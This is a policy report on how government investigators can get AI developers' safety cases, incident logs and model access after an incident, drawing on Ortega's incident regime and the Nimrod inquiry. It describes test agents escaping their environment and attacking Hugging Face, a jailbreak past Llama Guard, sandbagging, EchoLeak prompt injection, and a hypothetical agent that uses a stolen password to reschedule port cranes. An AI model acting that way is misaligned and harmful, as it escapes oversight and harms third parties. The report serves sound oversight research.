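# Government access to developers' documents and AI models when investigating an incident

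## What a government investigator needs after an AI incident

Developers of the most capable AI models train them in private and run them on computers they control. When one of these models helps to cause serious harm, for example by coaching an attacker or carrying out an attack itself, a public agency may open an investigation. The victim can hand over damaged machines and network logs, but the developer holds the model, the record of what it did and the results of its pre-release tests. Until July 2026, how a government should get this material was discussed mostly in policy papers. That month, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

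*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case in which a regulator can find out much less than a developer. A financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The developer can examine the training data and the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. It traces the fault with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The firm has its own logs and prompts, which support a finding of medium confidence. The regulator, which can only question the model from outside, can show that the assistant misbehaves but can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the text it received. It later learns that the developer has already updated the model. The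 confidence grades are Dehghantanha and Homayoun's own judgement, and they say that nobody has yet tried their method on a body of real investigations, though it seems unlikely that the ranking would be reversed.

An agency can ask the developer for four things to close this gap.

| What the agency asks for | What it consists of | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment documents | Above all the national security case: a structured argument, with evidence, that a model's deployment does not pose unacceptable national security risks | What did the developer expect to go wrong, and which safeguards did it rely on? |
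| Incident records | Transcripts of the model's inputs, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and outputs | What happened, and in what order? |
| API access | Use of the model through a programming interface on the developer's computers | Which inputs or tools made the harmful result possible, and would it happen again? |
| White-box access | The ability to inspect or change the model's internal workings | What inside the model contributed, and what else could set it off? |

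Investigators need records to establish what happened and access to the model to test why. Suppose a transcript shows a call to a network-scanning tool, followed by a successful break-in. The transcript establishes the order of events, but to learn whether the tool mattered, someone has to rerun the same model without it many times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Reruns are also needed to test the rest of the harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and lets it act repeatedly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that changing the harness can alter performance considerably even when the model stays the same. Reruns also depend on good records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) includes the web pages and other outside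 material that a model read among the inputs an investigator must have, since a reconstruction without them may leave out what triggered the model's behavior.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The usual terms for model access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. Black-box access allows a tester only to send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information or control, commonly a view of the logits, which are the scores a model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) before one is chosen. When a model refuses a request, a tester with the logits can see whether it came close to complying, which the refusal alone doesn't show.

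White-box access is the ability to inspect or change a model's weights, activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while it processes an input. Gradients measure how much a small change to an input or a weight would change the result, which makes them useful for finding inputs that defeat a safeguard.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in use. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is far too little for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to test, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and they cannot examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it. These positions are compatible, and an investigator has an advantage over an ordinary auditor because the transcript already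 contains at least one input that triggered the behavior under investigation.

Researchers define "grey-box" and "white-box" access differently. Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it beyond ordinary grey-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" to mean having the logs, prompts and settings of a deployed system without the weights. They include training data in white-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* generally leaves it out. An agency that demanded only "grey-box access" could therefore receive either a folder of logs or a live model, so it would do better to name the items it wants.

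The term "API access" can also be confusing, because it describes how access is delivered rather than how much is given. Paying customers who reach a model through an API usually have black-box access, with the developer's safety filters switched on. But the developer can give much more access through the same API by turning the filters off, revealing the chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before or between its actions), returning logits, or accepting fine-tuning jobs. The most extensive form is what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, in which an outsider can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. An investigator with this access could in principle do nearly everything that white-box access permits while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

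### Ortega's proposal for an incident regime

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a United States agency should have a legal right to this kind of evidence. Alejandro Ortega wrote the paper at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. His proposed regime has three phases and covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

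In the preparatory phase, a developer writes a national security case before it releases a model to the public. The case also determines what counts as an incident, which Ortega defines as "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case." If the developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help a non-expert to attack critical infrastructure, and it then finds the model coaching someone through an attack on an electricity substation, it has an incident to report even if the attack fails. A developer can therefore reduce its reporting by claiming less. Ortega concedes this and suggests that the agency could review each case before release to make sure that it contains at least broad claims, such as the absence of an unacceptable cyber risk. He does not specify how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim.

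The rapid response phase begins when the developer discovers an incident. It must notify the agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest, with a short account of the events, their effects and the steps it has taken. The deadline gives the developer some time to consult experts and reread its own case, but it is short because the agency may need to act at once. If necessary, the agency coordinates containment, for instance by bringing grid companies and other departments together after a power cut.

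The US government has since taken up incident notification. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

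Model access comes in the last phase, which Ortega calls "hardening defenses". Once the immediate danger has passed, the agency may use an "intelligence-gathering" authority to obtain documents, technical results and access to the model. It may then use a "security-strengthening" authority to order changes in safety and security procedures, and these orders can bind every developer with the same weakness. Descriptions of the model access vary slightly. One passage of the paper refers to "API or white-box access" and another to "extensive black-box access, some white-box access", while Apollo Research's own summary, *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), refers to "grey-box and some white-box access". Ortega notes that researchers cannot yet reliably determine from a model's internals why it produced an output, and he wants white-box access mainly to speed up black-box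 work.

The proposal deliberately covers only extreme threats to national security from models that a developer has released to the public. Ortega says that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use as well, but he does not include this in the regime. The regime as written would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the models were still being tested. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends that reporting rules cover training, evaluation and internal use, and the attack supports that broader scope.

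### The spear-phishing example

Ortega illustrates the regime with a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid. Someone uses a frontier model through its API to prepare spear-phishing messages (deceptive messages tailored to particular people) for grid employees, presumably to bring the grid down.

The developer discovers the misuse and checks its national security case. In that document, it had conceded that the model could help with a cyberattack but argued that the model was safe to release because its guardrails would resist jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety restrictions). The misuse weakens that claim, so the event is an incident. Six hours after the discovery, the developer calls the agency. It describes the attack, shares what it knows about the attacker's identity and plans, and says it has blocked access from the attacker's network addresses. The agency warns the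 grid operator, confirms that the attack has not yet happened, and passes the attacker's details to law enforcement.

The root cause analysis starts 20 days after the first report. The agency obtains the complete log of the attacker's interactions with the model: the API requests, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the tool use and the full chain of thought. It learns from the log that the attacker used a new jailbreak to get past Llama Guard, a small model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. Investigators then use the API and the logits to quickly test many variants of the input until they know which parts made the jailbreak work.

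The agency then orders the developer, and every other developer that has not been testing for spear-phishing, to add it to their national security cases. The agency also uses the API, the logits and the model's gradients to build new test inputs that would have got past the same filter, and orders developers to run these tests before they release a model.

Ortega wants the agency to establish whether an incident belonged to a class of threat that the developer had overlooked or to a known class that its safeguards failed to stop. This incident involved some of each. The developer had foreseen cyber misuse in general and trusted its guardrails to prevent it, but it had never measured how good the model was at spear-phishing. Transcripts would not reveal the missing measurement, so the investigator also needs the developer's documents.

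Ortega gives less detail about model access and does not say whether the agency receives logits from the filter or the main model. A harmful request has to get past both the filter and the main model's training to refuse, and someone who can only query the two together cannot easily tell which failed. To be sure of the cause, the agency would want to test the filter by itself.

The example also describes a relatively easy investigation. The attacker worked through the developer's own API, so a full log exists. The model is still available after 20 days, apparently unchanged. The agency has staff who can do the work, a matter Ortega expressly sets aside. The analysis also covers only how the attacker got round the safeguards. Ortega says model access should also help determine which inputs or tools enhanced the model's capabilities. For that, the agency would have to compare the model's performance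 with and without them, which it does not do in the example.

### Finding causes and assigning blame

Investigators use root cause analysis to find out why an incident happened and why the safeguards did not stop it. How far back they have to look depends on the incident. In the spear-phishing case, a person wrote the harmful input, and the investigators can stop once they know why it worked. When an AI agent misbehaves without an attacker, the cause may lie in its training.

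METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, made this argument after the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause. To do that, they would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ortega's example includes neither staff interviews nor training data. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, whereas Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

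An enforcement inquiry instead aims to decide whether somebody broke the law and what the consequences should be. Legal violations and incidents can occur independently. A developer may have met every legal duty and still fall victim to a jailbreak that nobody had seen before. It may also have misled the government about its tests in a way that had nothing to do with the incident.

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of accidents and has no regulatory powers, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that in the European Union, developers of the most capable models must investigate their own incidents, and authorities that find an infringement of the AI Act can impose fines or restrict a model's sale. Ortega would give a single agency the power both to diagnose a failure and to order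 its repair. He presents these orders as corrective, not as punishment, but a developer might well be guarded with investigators whose findings can lead to binding orders. It would be more guarded still if the findings could lead to a fine. GovAI recommends trials of safe harbour arrangements, which limit the legal risk for companies that report early and candidly.

The purpose of an investigation also affects how good the evidence has to be. An agency can reasonably order a better filter once it thinks the old one probably failed. A finding that has to survive a court challenge needs stronger support, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list intact evidence, reproducible results and a documented chain of custody (a record of who handled each item and how). It also needs proof that the model under examination is the one that caused the harm. Nobody can add these months later, so an agency that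 might end up in court has to collect evidence to the stricter standard from the first day, even if at first it only wants to know what went wrong.

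## The national security case written before deployment

The national security case is the best record an agency can get of what a developer believed about its model before anything went wrong. Ortega adapted it from the safety case, which engineers write in dangerous industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to the same paper. Engineers start writing a safety case when they begin to develop the system and are supposed to keep it current until they retire the system.

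In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues thought that nobody could yet write a complete safety case covering every risk from a frontier model. They offered a template for one risk, cyberattacks, and Ortega takes his example of a national security case from that template.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A case begins with a broad claim that nobody could test directly, such as that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer replaces it with narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to settle. Goemans and colleagues mostly do this in two ways. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts, so a claim about cyber risk becomes a separate claim about each kind of attack. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check. For example, the claim that the model is bad at finding software flaws becomes the claim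 that it fails a set of exercises in finding them.

Decomposition works only if the list of attacks is complete, and substitution works only if the exercises resemble the real task. The template shows these assumptions as separate claims beside the main argument, with their own evidence where there is any. The developer also writes down "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. An investigator may find the defeaters more useful than the claims, because they show where the developer already suspected a weakness.

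Developers can argue that a model is safe in several ways. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. In a control argument, the developer claims that the safeguards prevent the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm but claims that the model will reliably behave well. Goemans and colleagues chose the inability argument because it is the simplest and best understood. The developer in Ortega's spear-phishing example relied on its guardrails, so it used a control argument.

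More developers will probably have to do the same. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were reaching the company's own "critical" threshold for cyber capability by August 2026. A developer can hardly claim that such a model is incapable of a serious attack. The inability template still shows most clearly how a case fits together, and it remains usable for weaker models and other dangers.

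### From "no unacceptable cyber risk" to a human-uplift study

The cyber branch of the template starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. Goemans and colleagues don't say how much risk is acceptable. They assume somebody else has already decided this, after weighing the model's benefits against its dangers.

Goemans and colleagues then divide cyberattacks into conventional attacks, which use methods that defenders already understand, and novel ones. A developer can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so it instead promises to monitor the model's use, revise the case if something new turns up, and take the model offline in an emergency. They list two defeaters for this part of the case. The harm could come faster than the monitors can react, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to shut down its own product.

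For conventional attacks, the developer can list specific scenarios, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The template uses the example of a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend on the attack. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", somebody with one to three years of professional experience.

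Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This isn't obviously right, because an expert, who knows what to ask and can spot mistakes in the answer, may get more out of the same model than a beginner.

Evaluators can't have people attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, which are exercises that should predict performance in a real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a participant has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. To make the scores interpretable, the developer must show that these challenges are good predictors and find out how well non-experts and apprentices do on them without the model.

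The evidence at the bottom of the branch can come from a human-uplift study, a randomised trial of how much the model improves people's performance. The evaluators recruit people with roughly the analyst's skills and give the model to a random half of them, while the others rely on internet search. They then compare both groups' scores with the level apprentices reach.

Suppose non-experts solve 4 of 20 challenges without the model and 6 with it, while apprentices solve 11. The model has helped the non-experts but has not brought them to apprentice level, so the template's claim holds. Ortega describes the same kind of study as evidence that a novice does not improve at all with the model. By that stricter standard, the same result would refute the claim. If an agency and a developer had not agreed on the standard, they could easily argue after an incident about whether the result supported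 the claim.

A good result in the study wouldn't be enough by itself, because volunteers may be less determined than a real attacker and may not have quite the right skills. An attacker with some technical ability might also build a harness that turns the model into an agent, which might do better than a person typing questions into a chat window. Goemans and colleagues therefore want separate automated tests in which the model works as an agent.

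The main worry with these tests is underelicitation, which means that the evaluators failed to bring out what the model can do. They may not have tried hard enough with prompts, tools and fine-tuning. A well-resourced state may also have better training examples than they do, such as a private database of software flaws. The model might even underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this, but a developer would have to reassess that for a model released in 2026.

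Some assumptions in the template have no evidence behind them, including the assumption that the developer has identified every important cause of underelicitation. Goemans and colleagues admit that they don't know how to show that such lists are complete, and they call this perhaps the core challenge for the whole method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability case, based on capability limits that the model must not cross, and likewise does not claim that the case would be sound.

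### When an event counts as an incident

Under Ortega's rule, the developer compares each suspicious event with its case and reports the event if it weakens a claim. One passage of his paper widens the rule to events that weaken the evidence for a claim. The difference could matter if, for example, the developer discovers that a bug in its scoring program marked correct answers as wrong. Nobody has misused the model, and the claim that it can't help a non-expert may still be true, but the developer no longer has good grounds for the claim. The wider wording clearly makes this discovery reportable.

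The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines AI incidents by harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, reserve the term "AI incident" for events in which an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights or damage to property. An event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard". A "serious AI hazard" could plausibly lead to graver consequences, such as a death or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* adds that each country can still decide which incidents and hazards to deal with. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both actual and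 potential harm, which is closer to Ortega's usage.

Ortega uses an example to compare his rule with the OECD's serious-hazard test. A developer learns that someone is going to use its model to strengthen a distributed denial-of-service attack on a water treatment plant, which would flood the plant with internet traffic. Under the OECD test, the staff on duty have to judge whether the attack could plausibly cause serious harm. They would want to know whether the plant can run without its internet connection, and there may be nobody on duty who understands either water plants or cyberattacks. They might also wonder whether the disruption would be "irreversible", since a flood of traffic normally does damage only while it lasts.

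Under Ortega's rule, the staff look for a relevant claim in the case. If the developer claimed that the model can't help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and the person they discovered is a non-expert, the staff can report the event without working out what would happen to the water supply. This helps them meet a 24-hour deadline, because specialists did the difficult thinking months earlier.

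However, this advantage depends on how specific the case is. The branch described above covers finding and exploiting software flaws, and flooding a target with traffic requires neither. If the developer made no claim about denial-of-service attacks, the staff must rely on the general claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They must then decide whether the model's help was serious enough to be unacceptable, which is nearly the same question they would have faced under the OECD test. Ortega acknowledges that some events will be difficult to classify even when there is a case to consult.

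The two tests also count different events as incidents. A model that violates someone's intellectual property rights has caused an incident under the OECD definition, but probably hasn't weakened any claim about national security. The scoring bug undermines the developer's evidence, but it is hard to call it an event that could plausibly lead to injury or disruption. A government that wanted to learn about failed safety tests before anybody got hurt would do better with Ortega's rule, while one that wanted statistics on all the harm AI causes would do better with the OECD's.

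### Reading the case after an incident

An investigator starts with what happened and looks for the claim that, if true, would have made it impossible. Ortega distinguishes overlooked threats from failed safeguards, but it is useful to go further and separate four findings, because they require different evidence and remedies.

**The developer never considered the threat.** No scenario in the case matches the incident. The agency needs the drafts, meeting notes and expert advice behind the list of scenarios, because these show whether the developer missed the threat or knew about it and left it out. The agency can also check published research. In Ortega's example the developer had not foreseen spear-phishing, but Goemans and colleagues had named it as a method of attack in their 2024 template, so the omission would be hard to excuse. The agency also has to test how well the model performs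 the overlooked task, since the developer has no results to hand over. If other developers' cases have the same gap, the remedy has to cover them too.

**The developer considered the threat, but its evidence was wrong.** The developer claimed in its case that the model couldn't do something that it then did. The agency needs the test materials, the scores, the transcripts of individual test runs, and a record of the tools, prompts and fine-tuning that the evaluators tried. It can then repeat the tests and see whether the challenges were too unlike a real attack, whether the evaluators failed to bring out the model's full capabilities, or whether the participants were the wrong people.

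The agency also has to check that the claim was false. The claim in the template is about how much difference the model makes, so seeing a model coach a user through an attack isn't enough to disprove it. The user might have managed just as well with a search engine. To estimate the difference, the agency needs to know something about the attacker's skills and compare results with and without the model.

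**The safeguard failed.** The developer acknowledged that the model had the capability and relied on a safeguard, such as a filter or a monitoring team, to prevent the harm. The agency needs the results of the developer's tests of that safeguard, its settings on the day of the incident, and any alerts it produced. The agency should also find out whether the safeguard was running at all, because the remedy is better testing if a filter let through a new kind of jailbreak, but better management if someone had switched the filter off for one customer.

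**The conditions of use changed.** A case applies to a particular model in a particular setting, so a claim in it may become false within months. The developer may have trained the model further, connected it to new tools or allowed more computing time for each task. Customers may have built better harnesses around it. The agency therefore needs a dated history of the model's versions, settings and connections. It should also ask for the developer's procedure for revising the case, which is part of the evidence in the template, and check whether anyone followed it.

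The document alone often won't show whether the evidence was wrong from the start or the conditions changed later. Either way, the investigator has a claim that the model couldn't do the task and a model that plainly did it. The investigator can distinguish the two by repeating the original tests, with more effort, on the original version of the model. If the old version now passes, the evidence was bad. If it still fails and the newer version or harness succeeds, the change probably explains the result. This is possible only if the developer has kept the old version.

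An incident can also produce several findings at once. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI agents acted without a human attacker, whereas every attacker in the cyber template is a person or a state. Goemans and colleagues had called autonomous attacks speculative and left them for later research. A full case would have covered them in a separate branch on loss of control. An investigator who read only the cyber branch would conclude that the developer had overlooked the threat, so investigators need the entire case.

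### The Nimrod safety case

The United Kingdom has already held an inquiry in which a safety case was central. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

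The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to prepare and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two parts, and a Ministry of Defence team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In his executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that competent work on it would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

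The document listed the fire risk as Hazard H73, but BAE Systems had not assessed it properly and had left it "Open" and "Unclassified". Overall, 40% of the hazards were open and 30% were unclassified. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought plainly wrong. In the terms used above, people had considered the threat, but the evidence that they had dealt with it was missing or bad.

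The hot pipe dated from about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment from about 1989, long before work on the case began in 2001, so the case should have covered both. Someone who knew less of this history might have blamed a change in conditions instead, because the aircraft was old and the air force was using it more heavily than before.

Haddon-Cave had to look beyond the safety case to learn why it was so bad. He found that BAE Systems had deliberately hidden from its customer, at handover meetings, how many hazards remained open, and that QinetiQ had approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. These failures rested on a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A finished safety case would not include any of this, so an agency that investigates an AI incident will similarly need access to the drafts, the correspondence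 and the people who signed the document.

Haddon-Cave did this work without statutory powers, in an inquiry that sat on the ministry's own premises. He could start from the probable physical cause of the fire, which a military board of inquiry had already established even though most of the wreckage had disappeared. Someone investigating an AI incident may have to work out the cause and examine the case at the same time.

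In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that safety cases were too long, that outside consultants were paid to write them, and that auditors checked the process and ignored the substance. He said writers set out to prove that the equipment was safe and then concluded that it was. He wanted to rename the documents "Risk Cases" so that writers would look for dangers. He also repeated a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that argument diagrams easily dazzle people. Kelly's examples included the Claims Arguments Evidence notation, which Goemans and colleagues later used for their template.

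The template gives some protection against these failures because it requires developers to write down defeaters and look for outside reviewers. Still, its top claim is that the risk is acceptable, and the company that writes the case wants to sell the model. Haddon-Cave's remedy was to have the armed forces and their regulator write the cases, with help from the people who fly and repair the aircraft. This would be difficult to copy in AI, where the manufacturer also operates the system and nobody else knows it as well. A developer could at least involve the staff who run the model every day and deal with misuse, since they know things that the policy team doesn't.

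Haddon-Cave still favoured safety cases and called them invaluable when used properly. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement from December 2009, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

### Problems with Ortega's rule

The most obvious difficulty is that developers have an incentive to claim little, so Ortega would have the agency check that each case includes broad claims before the model is released. He gives the example of a developer that never mentions malware. If a beginner then uses the model to write and spread malware, the event still weakens the claims that cyber risk is acceptable and that the developer's list of scenarios is complete.

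This reply works for flagrant misuse. In less clear situations it loses some of the rule's appeal, because the staff on duty have to interpret a broad claim under time pressure, as in the water-plant example. An agency that reviews cases should therefore insist on specific claims about the most dangerous scenarios and define "unacceptable". Otherwise a developer can always maintain that its model's help was acceptable.

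Review also has drawbacks. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser who didn't read the reports. If the agency that reviewed a case later investigates an incident with the same model, it may be reluctant to find the case defective because it would be criticising its own work, a conflict Haddon-Cave didn't have in the Nimrod case.

The word "weakens", which Ortega leaves open, is harder to define. If a developer claims that its guardrails are robust, any new jailbreak that a hobbyist posts online weakens that claim a little. Taken literally, the rule would require a report on each jailbreak within 24 hours, and the agency would soon have more reports than it could read.

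One solution would be to attach probabilities to claims, which Goemans and colleagues suggest for other reasons. Suppose a developer is 95% confident, or odds of 19 to 1, that its model can't help a non-expert. It then observes an event that is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds fall to 19 to 4, and confidence drops to about 83%. If the event were only 1.1 times as likely, confidence would drop to roughly 94.5%. Both events weaken the claim, but the agency might require a report only when confidence falls below, say, 90%.

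However, the numbers would be largely guesswork, and a developer could choose them to suit itself. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk limits because they think nobody can yet measure such risks reliably. Building on the defeaters may be more practical. The developer and the agency could agree in advance on a list of events that always require a report, such as a jailbreak that works on most dangerous requests, or a confirmed attempt on critical infrastructure. Whether to report other events would remain a matter of judgement.

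Under Ortega's regime, developers write no national security case for unreleased models, even though eWeek reported that one of OpenAI's had reached outside systems during a test. Extending the regime to these models would require developers to write separate claims about their test environments and the permissions they give their models. A case for public release may rely on filters that testers switch off, and may include little about what the model can reach from inside the company's network.

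### The documents developers produce now

An agency investigating an incident today would find several documents that overlap with a national security case. The most familiar is the system card, a public report on a new model's test results and safeguards that the developer releases with the model. It provides much of the evidence that belongs at the bottom of Goemans and colleagues' diagram. The argument connecting the results to a conclusion about safety is often only implicit, and Goemans and colleagues wrote their template partly so that it would be spelled out. An investigator with only a system card may know that the model failed a set of hacking exercises but not which real attack the developer thought this ruled out.

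Risk reports, such as those Anthropic publishes, contain more of the argument because the developer explains how serious it thinks a danger is and why. This makes them more useful for finding out whether the developer considered a threat. To compare each claim with what happened in an incident, however, the agency would still need the detailed results and the assumptions behind them.

The Model Report under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI probably comes closest to Ortega's idea. The developer uses it to explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, and to name foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Those conditions would help an investigator decide whether a later change had made the assessment out of date. However, the report covers more than national security, and the developer doesn't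 have to arrange it as a tree of claims. Whether an agency outside the EU could obtain it depends on legal powers.

OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. The company has committed to consider at least every six months whether the Model Reports for its most capable models need an update, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if new integrations increase the risk. An investigator would look for these changes, so the revision dates could be important evidence.

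A framework of this kind describes how a company intends to assess its models in general. An investigator can use it to see which procedure the developer should have followed, but needs the report on the particular model to see what the developer concluded. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might evade human oversight. This coverage goes somewhat further than that of Ortega's regime.

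In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also proposed safety cases for training. Goemans and colleagues had expected that developers would eventually need them to decide whether to begin or continue a training run. Such a case would give investigators a record of what the developer expected from a model before the developer had a product to release. It would be harder to write than a case for deployment, because the developer can't test the finished model and has to predict its abilities. Much of the argument would have to rest on the security of the training environment and the staff's readiness to stop the run.

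## Records of the incident and preservation of the model

An investigator can read a national security case to learn what the developer expected, but has to reconstruct the run to find out what the model did. A saved conversation is rarely enough to reconstruct a run, especially when the model was working as an agent.

Suppose a freight company runs an AI agent that books unloading slots at a port. The company built the agent on a developer's model, which it rents through a cloud host, and added a browser tool from another supplier. One evening, a manager asks the agent to get a delayed container unloaded by morning. The agent searches the web and the company's email and finds a port engineer's old password. It uses the password to log in to the port's crane-scheduling system and moves the container to the front of the queue, and the cranes stop for nine hours.

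The cause might be the manager's request, a hidden instruction on a web page, a badly built harness or the model's training. The investigator needs ten kinds of record to determine which.

| Record | What it contains | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full inputs and outputs | Everything the model read and wrote, including emails and web pages | Did the idea of using the password come from the model or from a page it read? |
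| System and developer prompts | Standing instructions from the developer and the freight company | Had the company told the agent never to give up on a booking? |
| Tool calls and results | Each action and what came back | Did the crane system display a warning before the agent saved the change? |
| Chain of thought | The model's reasoning text | Did the reasoning mention that the password belonged to someone else? |
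| Model version | The exact version that ran that evening | Had an update the week before changed the agent's behaviour? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how random the outputs are), random seeds and similar settings | Would the model usually do this under the same settings, or was it a rare result? |
| Safeguard decisions | Filter scores, blocks and alerts | Did the filter miss the login, or did staff ignore an alert? |
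| Timestamps | The time of each event on each system | Did the cranes stop before or after the agent's change? |
| Account data | Owners of accounts and keys, and their permissions | Did the manager make the request, or had someone stolen the manager's login? |
| Network logs | Connections between machines | Did the agent reach other port systems that the transcript leaves out? |

The records have to cover every part of the agent. Perhaps the crane system displayed a warning, but the harness passed only the first few lines of the page to the model. The warning would then appear in the browser tool's log but not in the model's input. An investigator who saw only the tool's log would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the warning.

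### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan) sorts the possible causes of an incident into three classes and lists the information an investigator needs for each.

System factors are present whenever anyone uses the agent. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the harness. The port incident would have a system factor if training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any available means. To find one, an investigator needs the system's documentation, the logs and code of the harness, and a change log for each model version, as well as the transcript. The change log may not be enough to identify the cause. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial,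 had combined to cause it.

Contextual factors are specific to the occasion and include the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. Here they might be the manager's tight deadline, the agent's access to old emails, or hidden instructions on a web page. The investigator needs the user's prompts, the outside material the model read, and details of each tool, including its version, permissions, errors, and state before, during and after the run.

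Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. The agent might have overlooked the engineer's name beside the password, or treated possession of the password as permission to use it. Ezell and his co-authors use these categories to describe visible behaviour, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind. They would look for such errors by examining the reasoning text, the model's actions and the log metadata, and by rerunning the model. They don't list user prompts as evidence for this class. That seems too strict, because nobody can show that an agent misread a request without seeing the request.

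An incident can easily have causes in all three classes, and the classification only produces hypotheses for the investigator to test. Public information may not be enough to test them, as with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. From the published accounts, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the harness had not stopped the instructions, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish them from a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the activity logs and the reasoning text.

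Under the proposal, the initial incident report would contain only the exact model version, non-sensitive settings, basic facts about the tools and redacted logs. The developer would keep the complete logs and provide them if an investigator asked.

### How long developers keep records

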